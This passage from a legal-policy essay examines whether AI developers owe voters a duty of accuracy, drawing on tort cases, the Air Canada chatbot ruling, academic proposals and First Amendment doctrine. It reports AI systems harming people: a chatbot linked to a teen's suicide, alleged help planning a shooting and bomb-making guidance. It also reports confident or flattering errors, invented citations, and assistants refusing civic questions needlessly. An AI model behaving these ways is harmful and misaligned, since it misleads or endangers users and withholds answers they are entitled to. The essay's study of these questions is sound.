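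The plaintiffs lost on every claim. The court held that product liability covers physical objects, such as a book's paper and binding, but not the ideas in the book. The negligence claim failed because a publisher has no duty to investigate the accuracy of the books it publishes. Putnam could have taken on that duty by promising to check the book, but it had not. The judges also worried that making publishers liable for every error would inhibit free expression.

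These readers had a very sympathetic case, because they used the book for its intended purpose and the mistake nearly killed them. If they had no claim, a voter who makes an unnecessary trip to a county office seems unlikely to have one.

*Winter* might not fully protect an AI developer, for two reasons. First, Putnam bought finished copies of the encyclopedia from a British publisher and neither wrote nor edited it, so the question was whether it should have checked someone else's work. A developer builds the system that writes the answer, which makes it more like an author and publisher combined. Second, the court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which earlier cases had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might be similar. The comparison to charts seems to fit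 a tool that converts an address into a polling place better than an assistant that explains voter identification rules in paragraphs, which looks more like the mushroom book.

Courts have protected publishers from readers' lawsuits even when the publisher's own staff made the mistake. In *Gutter v. Dow Jones* (1986), an investor lost money after relying on a *Wall Street Journal* listing that misdescribed some bonds. The Ohio Supreme Court rejected his claim, mainly because a newspaper's readers are too large and indefinite a group for it to owe each of them a duty of care. ChatGPT's users are an even larger group, although each receives an individual answer.

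### Why Air Canada had to pay

A company can nevertheless be liable for carelessly giving someone false information, which is called negligent misrepresentation. Jake Moffatt won a claim on this basis against Air Canada in 2024, after the airline refused him a discount its chatbot had promised.

Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt relied on what the chatbot told him and paid the normal fare.

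The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, found that Air Canada owed the passenger a duty of care because he was its customer, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal also rejected the argument that he should have checked the chatbot's link, since customers had no reason to think that one part of the airline's website was more reliable than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

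*Moffatt* depended on the relationship between an airline and its passenger, though news reports often treated it as a ruling about AI errors in general. Air Canada was describing its own fares to someone deciding whether to buy from it. It wrote the policy, so it could not plausibly claim that the correct answer was hard to find. Only its customers were likely to rely on the statement, and Moffatt's loss was the difference between two fares. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It would probably have been the same if an employee had made the mistake by telephone.

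A general-purpose assistant that answers a question about voting is describing somebody else's rules, usually to a person who isn't buying anything connected with them. American law makes a claim even harder, because many states follow the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, which limits the claim to financial losses and to information supplied for guidance in business transactions. Only the person or fairly small group that the speaker meant to guide can sue. An accountant who prepares figures for a particular lender may owe that lender a duty, but a newspaper doesn't owe one to everyone who reads its financial pages.

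*Moffatt* fits some deployers better than developers. A moving company whose chatbot misstates its own prices is in almost exactly Air Canada's position. A city whose assistant gives the wrong deadline for its own permits is also speaking about its own services, although governments often have legal protection from lawsuits.

### What the Arizona voter could claim

The Arizona voter who took only her driver's licence to the polls could not sue for defamation, because the assistant's answer wasn't about her or anyone else. Candidates whom ChatGPT leaves out of lists of who is running have much the same problem, because being left out can lose them votes but isn't an accusation against them.

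Her best claim would be negligent misrepresentation, but she would have to persuade a court that the developer owed her a duty of care. *Winter* and *Gutter* weigh against such a duty, and voting isn't a business transaction. A paid subscription might help a little, because it would make her the developer's customer, as Moffatt was Air Canada's. But the developer would reply that it sold her access to an assistant and did not promise that each answer would be complete.

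She would then have to prove that the answer was misleading even though every statement in it was true. Courts sometimes treat a half-truth as a misrepresentation, and she would have a reasonable argument because she asked what she must bring and the answer implied that a licence was enough. She would need a saved copy of the conversation, because the assistant might give her lawyer a better answer to the same question. She would also need evidence that the developer had been careless, perhaps that it had never tested its assistant on Arizona's rules or that a competitor's assistant included the missing condition.

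The developer would argue that the voter should not have relied on the answer alone. If she had used ChatGPT, the developer could point to terms like those in *Walters*. If she had read a summary above her search results, Durkin's reasoning in *Keene* would help her, but he was deciding how an ordinary reader would understand an accusation, not whether a voter had reasonably relied on advice.

Even then, she might have no loss that a court would compensate. With a short delay or a second trip, she would lose some time and perhaps a few dollars in petrol, and no lawyer would take the case for that.

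A lost vote is far more serious, and courts have let people sue for money over one. In *Nixon v. Herndon* (1927), the Supreme Court let a Black Texan sue the election officials who had refused his ballot because of his race. But those officials had deliberately denied him a constitutional right. A private company that gave incomplete advice did not refuse anyone's ballot, and a claim for negligent misrepresentation normally covers only financial loss. The voter would also have to show that she would have brought the utility bill if the assistant had mentioned it, and that officials would then have counted her vote.

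Suppose a county official had written to the developer a month earlier and explained exactly what the answer left out. If the error had been a false accusation against a candidate, such a letter could have been the candidate's best evidence of actual malice. The letter would help the voter prove that the developer was careless, but she would still need a court to find that the developer owed her a duty of care.

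## On what basis could developers owe a duty to be accurate?

The rules for carriers, intermediaries and publishers don't create a duty of care for civic answers, so anyone who wants one has to argue for it. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) of the Oxford Internet Institute, is the fullest such argument. They searched European law for a duty to be truthful, found only fragments of one and proposed a new duty.

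### Careless speech

Wachter and colleagues call the problem "careless speech". A model's output counts only if it answers a factual question in a way an average user would reasonably take as true and has at least one of several faults, such as a false statement, missing context, a narrow choice of sources, no sign of uncertainty, or references that are absent or don't support the text.

The answer that led the Arizona voter to go to the polls without her utility bill counts as careless, because it left out a condition she needed to know about. It wasn't a lie, since nobody meant to deceive her. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for the speech of someone who wants to persuade and doesn't care about the truth. The answer doesn't quite fit that description either, because developers do tune their models partly for accuracy. Wachter and colleagues attribute the carelessness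 to the company. A model can't be careful or careless, but its developer decides how much accuracy matters compared with sounding helpful or winning customers.

The definition of careless speech is too broad to be a test for liability. "November 3" is the correct date of the 2026 midterms, but an assistant's answer would count as careless speech if it gave that date without a source. The researchers accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether a particular answer qualifies. The concept works better as a list of faults for developers to reduce.

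Careless speech misinforms the person who reads it and, over time, erodes the knowledge a society shares. The researchers set aside further losses to the misinformed person because they think existing law already deals with them. That seems too optimistic, at least in the United States, where the Arizona voter would probably have no claim.

### What European law required

The researchers surveyed European law as it stood in early 2024. Freedom of expression covers false statements as well as true ones, and the European Court of Human Rights has held that people have no right to be protected from false content. But advertisers must describe products accurately, journalists must aim for reliable information, scientists must not fabricate results, and national laws require archives to keep correct records. Most of these narrower duties fall on public bodies or on members of particular professions.

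Governments can restrict a private business in the public interest. For example, the EU's highest court accepted a rule against marketing wine as "easily digestible" because of the risk to public health. But when Wachter and colleagues wrote, no court had recognised accurate information as such an interest, and they concede that careless speech doesn't fit easily among the interests courts have recognised.

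Technology law had similar gaps. The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, but this does not help users judge whether an answer is right. The liability rules then under negotiation mainly covered death, injury, damaged property and lost data. The researchers concluded that developers fit neither the rules for platforms, which host what others write, nor the rules for professionals, who give advice themselves.

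They found the most promising precedent in a German case about Google's autocomplete. When people typed the name of a food-supplement company's chairman, Google suggested adding "fraud" and "Scientology". He sued and lost in two lower courts, but the Federal Court of Justice ruled in his favour in 2013. The court knew that the suggestions reflected other people's searches, but reasoned that users still expect them to have some real connection to the name. It did not require Google to filter suggestions in advance, only to act once someone reported a violation and then prevent similar ones.

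A rule like that could require developers to fix errors that people report. But the chairman won because the suggestions damaged his reputation, so neither his case nor the Munich ruling on AI Overviews helps a reader who was merely misinformed.

### The duty they propose

Wachter and colleagues propose a duty, mostly about process, for developers and for businesses that build narrower tools on their models. These companies would have to minimise careless speech, bring their models closer to the facts, draw on a wide range of sources and report publicly on how they do this. In the University of Oxford's *Large Language Models pose a risk to society and need tighter regulation*, the researchers add that truthfulness should rank above persuasiveness, helpfulness and profit.

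The proposal follows the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people should decide which claims to accept through open debate among equals, where anyone can object. It deliberately doesn't name anyone to decide what is true. Developers would consult local people on contentious topics, and the public would have a say in how companies tune their models.

This procedure suits a disputed episode in a country's history much better than a registration deadline. A voter who asks for the deadline needs the date, and a range of perspectives would only confuse her. Ranking truthfulness above helpfulness is also awkward because it can favor responses like Google's bare lists of election links, which were truthful but not very helpful.

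### A narrower standard

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard that would be easier to enforce. It would forbid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Evaluators would consider what information the system had, what current AI can do and how much certainty the subject allows. Nobody would have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that the statement hurt anyone.

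The Arizona answer would not violate this standard. Evans and colleagues want AI systems to avoid misleading people with true statements, but they consider that goal too vague to enforce at first. They suggest that users protect themselves with follow-up questions, such as whether a day of research would change their minds. That might work for someone who is already suspicious, but the Arizona voter had no reason to be. A civic duty could instead apply their feasibility test to omissions, so that an assistant would breach the duty by leaving out a condition in the official rule that it could feasibly have included.

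### Why ask more of developers than of newspapers?

Scholars have since become somewhat more willing to hold developers responsible. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) reports a consensus that developers are not platforms and shouldn't have platforms' legal defences. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) concludes that the provider must bear some legal responsibility, but partly because a chatbot explained how to start building a radioactive bomb. It is much easier to agree on responsibility for that answer than for an incomplete list of identification documents.

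*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the law needs no new rights or categories, because defamation law already applies whether a mistake comes from a human slip or a carelessly designed machine. This argument is persuasive for defamation. But if the law treats an assistant like a human writer, the Arizona voter has no claim, since a newspaper wouldn't have owed her an accurate answer either. Supporters of a new duty have to explain why developers should owe more than newspapers do.

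Evans and colleagues give two reasons. First, the usual checks on human dishonesty work less well on software. Many laws against falsehood require an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish in a model. A company that wants employees to lie also risks one of them exposing it, a risk that is smaller with software. Second, high standards may be less of a burden for AI. A developer can test a model before release and keep records of what it writes, while constant surveillance of human speakers would be intolerable.

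These reasons show that a stricter rule for developers could be sensible, but they are mostly about lies and do little to explain why a developer owes anything to a voter it misinformed by accident. Five other grounds address that question more directly.

### Control over the answer

People usually hold someone responsible for a harm she could reasonably have prevented. A developer chooses the training data, decides what to reward during tuning and can connect the model to official election data. In de la Fuente and colleagues' test, some models did far better than others on the same state's rules, so the developers of the weaker ones could presumably have improved them.

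A developer's control over its AI system supports a duty to test the system, give it good sources and correct it. Similarly, we expect a water company to test its supply even though it doesn't choose which glass gets contaminated. The developer doesn't control each sentence the system produces, which is a good argument against holding it liable for every error.

The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) objects on different grounds. It treats choices about training data, tuning and safeguards as expressive, so the more control a developer has, the more it resembles an editor whom the government should leave alone. Even if the US Constitution protects those choices, they could still give developers moral responsibilities, which editors also have.

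Control also helps divide blame when several parties contribute to an error. Evans and colleagues would excuse a falsehood that came from an outside source if there were good reasons to trust that source. An assistant would therefore not be negligent if it repeated a wrong date from a county's newly updated website, but it probably would be if it took its dates from the Arizona Secretary of State's page of 2020 deadlines, because those dates are visibly old.

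But control only shows who could carry out the duty, not that they owe it. A novelist, for example, controls every word of a book but wrongs nobody by putting an election in the wrong month.

### Reliance on a confident answer

People may well plan their voting around an assistant's answer, as they wouldn't around a novel. The voter asks because she doesn't know the rule, the assistant answers confidently, and the company has encouraged her to use it for such questions. Wachter and colleagues collected examples of this encouragement and the warnings that came with it. Microsoft promoted its Bing assistant with the phrase "Get an actual answer" but advised users to double-check the facts before making decisions. Google told people to double-check Gemini's responses and gave them a button for doing so, but warned that the button could also make mistakes.

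Tuning may make a model's answers sound more reliable than they are. Wachter and colleagues cite evidence that human raters find assertive answers more believable, so a model tuned on their ratings can learn to sound confident.

Even people with strong reasons to check for errors sometimes don't, which weakens developers' reply that users know about errors and can check. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes courts sanctioning lawyers and people representing themselves for citing cases that don't exist or don't support their arguments. In October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. These cases show that training and the threat of punishment, neither of which an ordinary voter has, aren't always enough to make people check. They can't be used to estimate how often lawyers fail to check, because careful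 lawyers don't end up in them.

Omissions are also harder to check for than false statements. A lawyer can look up a citation and discover that the case does not exist, but the Arizona voter could have confirmed every statement she received and still not known to bring her utility bill. To find the missing rule, she would have had to read the full official page, which would have left her little need for the assistant.

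Only reasonable reliance creates a duty, and what is reasonable depends on the question. A user can reasonably expect the right answer about a deadline, but someone who asks which party will manage the economy better should expect other people to disagree with whatever the assistant writes.

### The same error for everyone

A poll worker who misunderstands the identification rule may misinform a few dozen people in a day. Other poll workers will make different mistakes, and many will make none. But a model can give the same wrong answer to nearly everyone who asks, as most models did when they gave Arizona's old deadline for fixing a ballot signature. Errors that occur mainly in Spanish also mislead one group of voters more than others.

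American judges sometimes express reasonable care as a comparison. A precaution is worth taking if its cost is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. For an error that reaches many people, the comparison becomes

*B* < *N* × *p* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *N* the number of people who receive the answer, *p* the chance that the error harms any one of them, and *L* the average loss. Suppose that checking one state's identification rules costs $2,000, that the error harms one reader in a hundred, and that each of those people loses $50 worth of time. With 100 readers the expected loss is $50, so the check isn't worth the money. With 100,000 readers it is $50,000, and skipping the check looks careless. The figures are invented, but the cost of checking a rule hardly grows with the audience, while the expected harm grows in proportion to it.

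The audiences are large. Schneier and Sanders cite tests in which about 10 percent of Google's AI summaries contained mistakes, and calculate that this means 16,000 erroneous summaries a second. They assume that each of Google's five trillion annual searches produces a summary, so the real figure must be lower, but it would still be very large.

An assistant with many users also gives many correct answers, and one that is right nine times in ten may leave people better informed than they would be without it. That is a good reason not to ban assistants. But a doctor who has cured a thousand patients still owes proper care to the next one, and a good overall record likewise doesn't excuse developers for errors they could have prevented.

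Courts have also treated a large audience as a reason to deny a duty. In *Gutter*, the court reasoned that a newspaper had too many readers to owe each of them a duty. It was worried about unlimited liability. A legislature can address that worry without excusing companies from checking for accuracy, either by capping damages or by leaving enforcement to a regulator.

Evans and colleagues warn that if a standard makes people trust AI more, they will rely on it for bigger decisions, and the errors that remain could do more damage. They still expect total harm to fall, and recommend extra verification when the stakes are high. For voting, that is a reason to keep the link to the official source even when the assistant is usually right.

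### Profit

Another ground is that a company that earns money from answering questions should pay for the harm its bad answers cause. Otherwise it keeps the revenue while voters and election offices deal with the mistakes. Schneier and Sanders add that companies would have a perverse incentive to replace human writers, lawyers and doctors with AI if doing so also freed them from responsibility for errors.

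Profit is the weakest of the five grounds. Newspapers make money from their readers without owing them accuracy, and a nonprofit that publishes a free voter guide should surely take as much care as a company that charges for one. A developer might also lose money on every election question it answers.

The argument is more useful as a reply to complaints about cost. Developers choose to offer assistants that answer questions on nearly any subject, and they could exclude questions about elections if checking the answers properly cost too much. Evans and colleagues would set standards low enough to keep most uses of AI affordable and raise them as the technology improves. Where a falsehood would be especially harmful, they would require a minimum standard even if it made some products too expensive to offer. Profit also creates a conflict of interest, since a company may earn more by pleasing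 a user than by correcting her.

### Harm that nobody can sue over

Some damage is spread too widely for anyone to have a claim. Wachter and colleagues compare it to environmental harm, which builds up from many small contributions. They cite the Scots-language Wikipedia as one precedent. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote much of it by looking up individual words in a dictionary. Few people noticed, and the articles gave readers a false picture of the language. The researchers later found ChatGPT writing Scots as though it were English with an accent. They expect language models to produce similar errors, and expect those errors to enter the training data of later models.

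A version of this problem has already occurred in elections, where AI-generated websites misled the chatbots that wrote voter guides for the Washington Post. When assistants leave out candidates in a race, they also harm people other than the candidates and the users who asked, because everyone has an interest in voters knowing who is running.

But the evidence of long-term damage is limited. The researchers themselves say that the damage can't yet be fully assessed, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that people learned about as much from chatbots as from search engines. Regulation could also make the problem worse. If a regulator pushed every assistant towards the same approved sources, the public might hear a narrower range of views on contested subjects.

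This ground therefore can't justify a broad duty by itself, but it helps explain who should enforce a narrower one. The Arizona voter has little reason to sue over a wasted trip, and thousands of such trips may not produce a single lawsuit. A regulator could act on the pattern without having to find one voter who lost enough to sue.

### Four models for the duty

Control, reliance and scale together make a reasonable case for a duty to take care. Scholars have tried to give such a duty a legal form by comparing developers to people and businesses that already owe one.

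#### Information fiduciary

A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put someone else's interests first. In 2016 the law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies as "information fiduciaries", mainly because of the personal data they hold. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) extends the idea to AI assistants. Developers have wide discretion over matters that affect users' welfare. Users can't inspect what developers do, and they come to depend on the product over time.

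Those facts aren't enough to make a developer a fiduciary, because employers have similar power over employees without being their fiduciaries. Lange argues that a company also makes an implied promise when it designs an assistant to behave as though it acts for the user, and that fiduciary law can enforce this promise even when the contract denies it. On this view, disclaimers like the ones that helped OpenAI in *Walters* would not necessarily rule out a fiduciary duty.

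Four duties follow: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Loyalty would restrict tuning that keeps people engaged against their interests, and care would require the company to monitor for harm across its users. A company could breach these duties without causing measurable loss, so the Arizona voter wouldn't have to put a dollar value on her second trip.

The comparison fits people who have used an assistant for months and told it a lot about themselves. It works much less well for a voter who reads one AI summary above her search results, although many people get civic information that way. Lina Khan and David Pozen have also objected to Balkin's proposal, arguing that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of users.

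#### Professional adviser

Clients rely on lawyers and doctors because they can't judge the advice themselves. The law professor Claudia Haupt describes professions as knowledge communities and holds that professionals' advice should reflect what their profession accepts. Under a comparable duty, a developer would have to meet the standard of a competent adviser when its assistant answers questions about election rules.

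Such an adviser would have helped the Arizona voter by asking, "Does your licence show your current address?" rather than reciting the whole statute. An assistant can ask the same question, and doing so is often better than giving a longer answer.

Professionals sometimes have to correct themselves as well. *Honest but Wrong* (2026) cites the American Bar Association's model rule that a lawyer who has made a false statement of material fact or law to a court must correct it. It argues that a speaker who later discovers a mistake and says nothing hasn't violated a duty to be honest only at the moment of speaking, so it adds a continuing duty. If a court changed a ballot deadline in October, a developer with this duty might have to notify people who had received the old date in September. But the lawyers' rule protects courts, not members of the public who ask a question.

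The main weakness of this model is that AI developers don't belong to a profession with shared standards, licences and a body that can discipline them. Professionals also work in one field, while an assistant will discuss ballot deadlines, tax and heart disease in a single conversation. Wachter and colleagues think professional duties transfer more easily to narrow tools, such as a chatbot that sorts patients by urgency. A county's voting assistant would be a civic example of such a tool.

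#### Agent of the company

Schneier and Sanders want the law to treat AI systems as agents of whoever deploys them. A company is bound by a contract its human representative signs, and they think it should also be bound when software does the same work. This is a sensible rule, and it would block the excuse Air Canada tried to use.

But agency only determines whose words they are and doesn't create a duty to be accurate. In the United States, a company that hires people to write its summaries is generally not liable to readers for inaccuracies in them, although Schneier and Sanders write that it would be. The mushroom collectors in *Winter* and the investor in *Gutter* both sued over inaccurate information and lost.

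It may also become less clear whose agent an assistant is. Schneier and Sanders mention a partnership between Visa and OpenAI to build assistants that make purchases on a user's behalf. An assistant that filled in a voter's registration form would also be acting for her, and the developer could argue that she was responsible for checking the form.

#### Maker of a defective product

Product liability depends on whether the thing a company sells was unreasonably dangerous. Figueroa (2026), in *The Mutations of Machine Speech*, contrasts treating an AI system in law as a speaker with rights and treating it as a product that can mislead consumers. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites work by Nina Brown that applies product liability to defamation by chatbots.

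This model suits repeated errors well because the test is whether a safer design was available, so nobody has to discover what an employee knew. For the Arizona voter, a safer design might have been a connection to verified state data or a routine test for missing conditions. A product duty could also include something like a recall, in which the developer corrects the fault for all users once it learns of it.

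Product law is hard to apply to a lost vote because it developed around injuries and damaged property. American courts have also been reluctant to treat the ideas in a book as a product. *Garcia*, the suit over a teenager's suicide, might have tested how far the product theory extends to chatbots, but Figueroa notes that the parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle.

None of these models fits completely. The professional adviser is the best guide to what a good civic answer contains, while product law offers the best guidance on how a company should find and fix errors that affect thousands of people. A legislature could borrow from both without declaring that developers are professional advisers or product manufacturers.

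### Errors and refusals

Developers can fairly say that no language model is always right. *Commit or Abstain?* cites one evaluation in which even specialised legal research tools, some of them sold as free of invented content, produced such content in 17 to 33 percent of queries. Across eight generations of ChatGPT models, the rate of invented citations didn't fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

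This is a decisive objection to a duty never to be wrong, but not to a duty of reasonable care. Under Evans and colleagues' test, a developer is negligent only if its system could feasibly have recognised the problem. Competitors provide useful evidence of feasibility, because a developer can't easily call an error unavoidable when another assistant avoids it. That defence is much stronger when every assistant fails because the state hasn't published the change.

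A company might also respond to a new duty by having its assistant refuse civic questions. Schneier and Sanders don't mind that liability could make some uses of AI unprofitable. Their position is reasonable for an AI doctor that gives dangerous advice, but less convincing for voting information, because someone who gets no answer may not find a better one elsewhere. Evans and colleagues recognise that a system that makes no statements is trivially truthful, and want developers to aim for usefulness as well. The duty would therefore need to discourage unnecessary refusals.

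### Questions with an official answer

Evans and colleagues take seriously the common worry that an accuracy duty would need an official judge of truth. Political interests could capture such a judge and use the position for censorship or propaganda, and even an honest judge might entrench a mistaken consensus. Leaving companies to judge isn't neutral either. Brent Mittelstadt, one of the Oxford researchers, warns that a few large firms are gaining the power to decide which sources are reliable and "ultimately what is true".

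These worries have little force when the question is about procedure. The state already sets the registration deadline, so a regulator gains no new power over the truth by comparing an assistant's answer with the published rule. Officials make mistakes, and they sometimes disagree with courts, as they did over undated ballot envelopes in Pennsylvania. But some sources have more legal authority than others, so a binding court ruling overrides a county's leaflet. If the rule is unsettled, an assistant can answer accurately by telling the voter so.

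The other arguments are also strongest here. The voter can reasonably expect one correct answer, the developer can check it against a known source, and a mistake can make her lose her vote. A duty would also address a known weakness. Wachter and colleagues explain that models do well on questions whose answers appear often in their training data and worse on time-sensitive ones. If a deadline changed last spring, for example, most of the text a model learned from may still give the old date.

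The case is much weaker on contested political questions. Evans and colleagues use the example of whether minimum wage laws increase unemployment, a question on which informed people disagree without making obvious errors. They would treat a flatly confident answer as negligent but allow an assistant to take a view if it acknowledged the disagreement. An assistant could also report what surveys of economists have found, because that can be checked.

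The same approach would work for voter identification laws. An assistant that gave the wrong number of states with such laws would have made an ordinary factual error. If it stated as settled fact that the laws have no effect on turnout, its developer might have to show that the evidence justified such confidence. But a duty to be accurate could not settle whether the laws are worth having.

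## How far do free-speech rights limit an accuracy duty?

In the United States, a duty to be accurate about voting procedures would face a First Amendment challenge, because it would make developers answer to the government for what their assistants write. The Supreme Court's decisions suggest that a state could ban deliberate lies about how to vote and probably require a link to an official source. Courts would be much more likely to strike down a rule against careless mistakes, and would almost certainly strike down a general duty to tell the truth.

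Leaving enforcement to private lawsuits wouldn't avoid a First Amendment challenge. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, traces this to *New York Times v. Sullivan*, in which the Supreme Court treated an Alabama libel award as an exercise of state power. Tone works for FIRE, a free-speech group that opposes broad liability for AI output.

### Whose right is at stake?

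The assistant has no free-speech rights of its own, because software is not a "person" under the Bill of Rights. A federal appeals court said the same of Blackie, a supposedly talking cat, after his owners raised his right to free speech in a dispute with a Georgia city, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

Companies and users have free-speech rights. A developer could claim that an answer is its own expression, because it chose the training data and tuned the model. A user could claim a right to receive the answer, regardless of who or what wrote it. EFF argues that both claims can apply to a chatbot's output, and that the output can also involve the expression of the user who prompted it. Some critics reply that nobody is speaking when a chatbot produces an answer.

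The answer affects which rules a state could write. If the assistant's reply to the Arizona voter was the developer's expression, a law requiring it to mention old addresses would force the developer to speak. If only the user's right matters, the same law looks much less objectionable, since she wanted to know the whole rule. The main danger would then be a law so strict that companies stopped answering. If nobody has a right, a legislature could require assistants to say almost anything, whether that was the correct deadline or the governor's preferred account of the last election.

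### The argument for protection

*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, bases free-speech protection on the right to receive information and the right to edit. For the right to receive information, Barthold relies on cases such as *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made the Post Office hold back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court held that the law restricted the addressee's rights. Barthold concludes that a reader's right doesn't depend on where a text came from.

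*Lamont* is a somewhat awkward precedent for an assistant's mistakes. As Barthold acknowledges, people wrote the propaganda in that case. Corliss Lamont also wanted to read it, whereas no voter wants to get the wrong registration deadline from an assistant.

In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court reversed a Los Angeles bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book because the ordinance didn't require proof that he knew what was in it. The Court reasoned that booksellers facing such a rule would sell fewer books, so the public would lose lawful ones too. Similarly, a developer liable for every wrong answer might stop its assistant from giving many correct ones. But *Smith* concerned liability without any fault, so it doesn't settle whether a state may punish carelessness.

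Barthold also argues that developers are editors, because they select training data, set objectives and decide what a model should refuse. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People blamed Google for the message, and Google changed the product. This shows that a developer can influence what its model expresses in general. It is weaker evidence that a particular list of identification documents was an expressive choice, since nobody at the company meant to tell the Arizona voter that her licence was enough. Barthold replies that some human choice along the way is sufficient, since the First Amendment protects Jackson Pollock's paintings even though he didn't know where each drop of paint would land.

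Even if many chatbot answers are protected speech, as Lyons (2026) concludes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, developers are not immune from liability. *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* adds that the law can still punish output whose content the First Amendment doesn't cover.

### The argument against

One objection to treating AI output as protected speech is that a model doesn't mean anything by its words. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026) cites a 2021 article by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, which described a language model as stitching words together "without any reference to meaning". The article's comparison of models to parrots is now a poor description of what they can do, but the legal point concerns intent, and a very capable system may still have no intent to communicate. In *AI Outputs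 Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), law professor Peter Salib makes the related argument that developers don't know what their models will write, and that users are reading the answer rather than speaking.

In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects chatbots only weakly. *Moody* left open whether it protects feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and Thayer thinks a chatbot, which responds to each user's prompts, is also more like a tool than a speaker. Thayer also cites the Supreme Court's decision to uphold the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it. The Court accepted that concern about data collection, which is unrelated to what people say, was enough to justify the law.

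Thayer's argument offers limited support for an accuracy duty. The article is about protecting children, and Thayer recommends account requirements, age checks and disclosures. Thayer advises legislators to avoid content-based rules, which depend on what someone says. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to such rules, so the state must show that it is pursuing a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. An accuracy duty is content-based because a regulator has to read an answer to know whether it breaks the rule.

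The case for some protection is stronger, mainly because without it governments could dictate what models say. Barthold asks readers to imagine a president ordering every model to agree that the 2020 election was stolen. That danger is a powerful reason to protect political answers, but a much weaker reason to protect misstatements of a registration deadline, since the state sets the deadline anyway.

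### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling on this question did not settle it. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. He died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google.

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, notes that they apparently relied on users' right to receive the chatbot's words and didn't claim to be publishing anything themselves. This meant they could still deny being publishers if they were later sued for defamation, but they gave up some of their best arguments.

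On May 21, 2025, Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", because the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared the chatbot to video games and social media, which courts have protected. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), Conway thought the similarity mattered less than whether the output itself conveyed ideas. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, where Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model.

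Goldman objects that words strung together are speech by definition, so Conway should have asked who was speaking. This objection seems right. Also, Barrett had only raised the question, in an opinion that doesn't bind other courts.

Conway let the product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, rather than the ideas it expressed. Goldman considers this distinction meaningless because nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app does. Even if the distinction is sound, it wouldn't help a misinformed voter, whose complaint is about the content of an answer.

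*The Listener's First Amendment* points out that the case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the order. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review reported that courts had still given no definitive guidance. A ruling could come from a suit over a shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in the attack alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, and disputes OpenAI's First Amendment defence.

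Some judges have become less willing to treat automated choices as expression. Techdirt's critical article *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) reports that in August a court in San Jose protected blocking speech but not recommending it. If other courts agree, developers will find it harder to argue that everything their systems produce is expression.

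### When a state can punish a falsehood

If courts do treat an assistant's answers as speech, the state would need a good reason to punish the false ones. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down a federal law that made it a crime to falsely claim to hold the Medal of Honor. Four of the six justices concluded that falsity alone doesn't remove First Amendment protection, although the government can punish lies in recognised categories such as fraud, perjury and defamation.

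Those four also suggested that the government could publish a database of medal winners, so that anyone could expose a liar. A developer would argue by analogy that a state should publish its voting rules clearly and let voters check an assistant's answers against them. But people at a public meeting can rebut a boast made there. An assistant answers one person in private, so election officials cannot correct what it says.

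Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan supplied the other two votes and applied a less demanding test. They saw less danger in laws restricting false statements about easily verifiable facts than in laws restricting false statements about subjects such as history or religion. Registration deadlines are easy to verify, so their opinion is the more favorable one for an accuracy duty.

In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Court struck down Minnesota's ban on political clothing at polling places, but said in a footnote that it did not doubt states could prohibit "messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures". The remark wasn't necessary to the decision, so it doesn't bind lower courts, but they would probably take it seriously.

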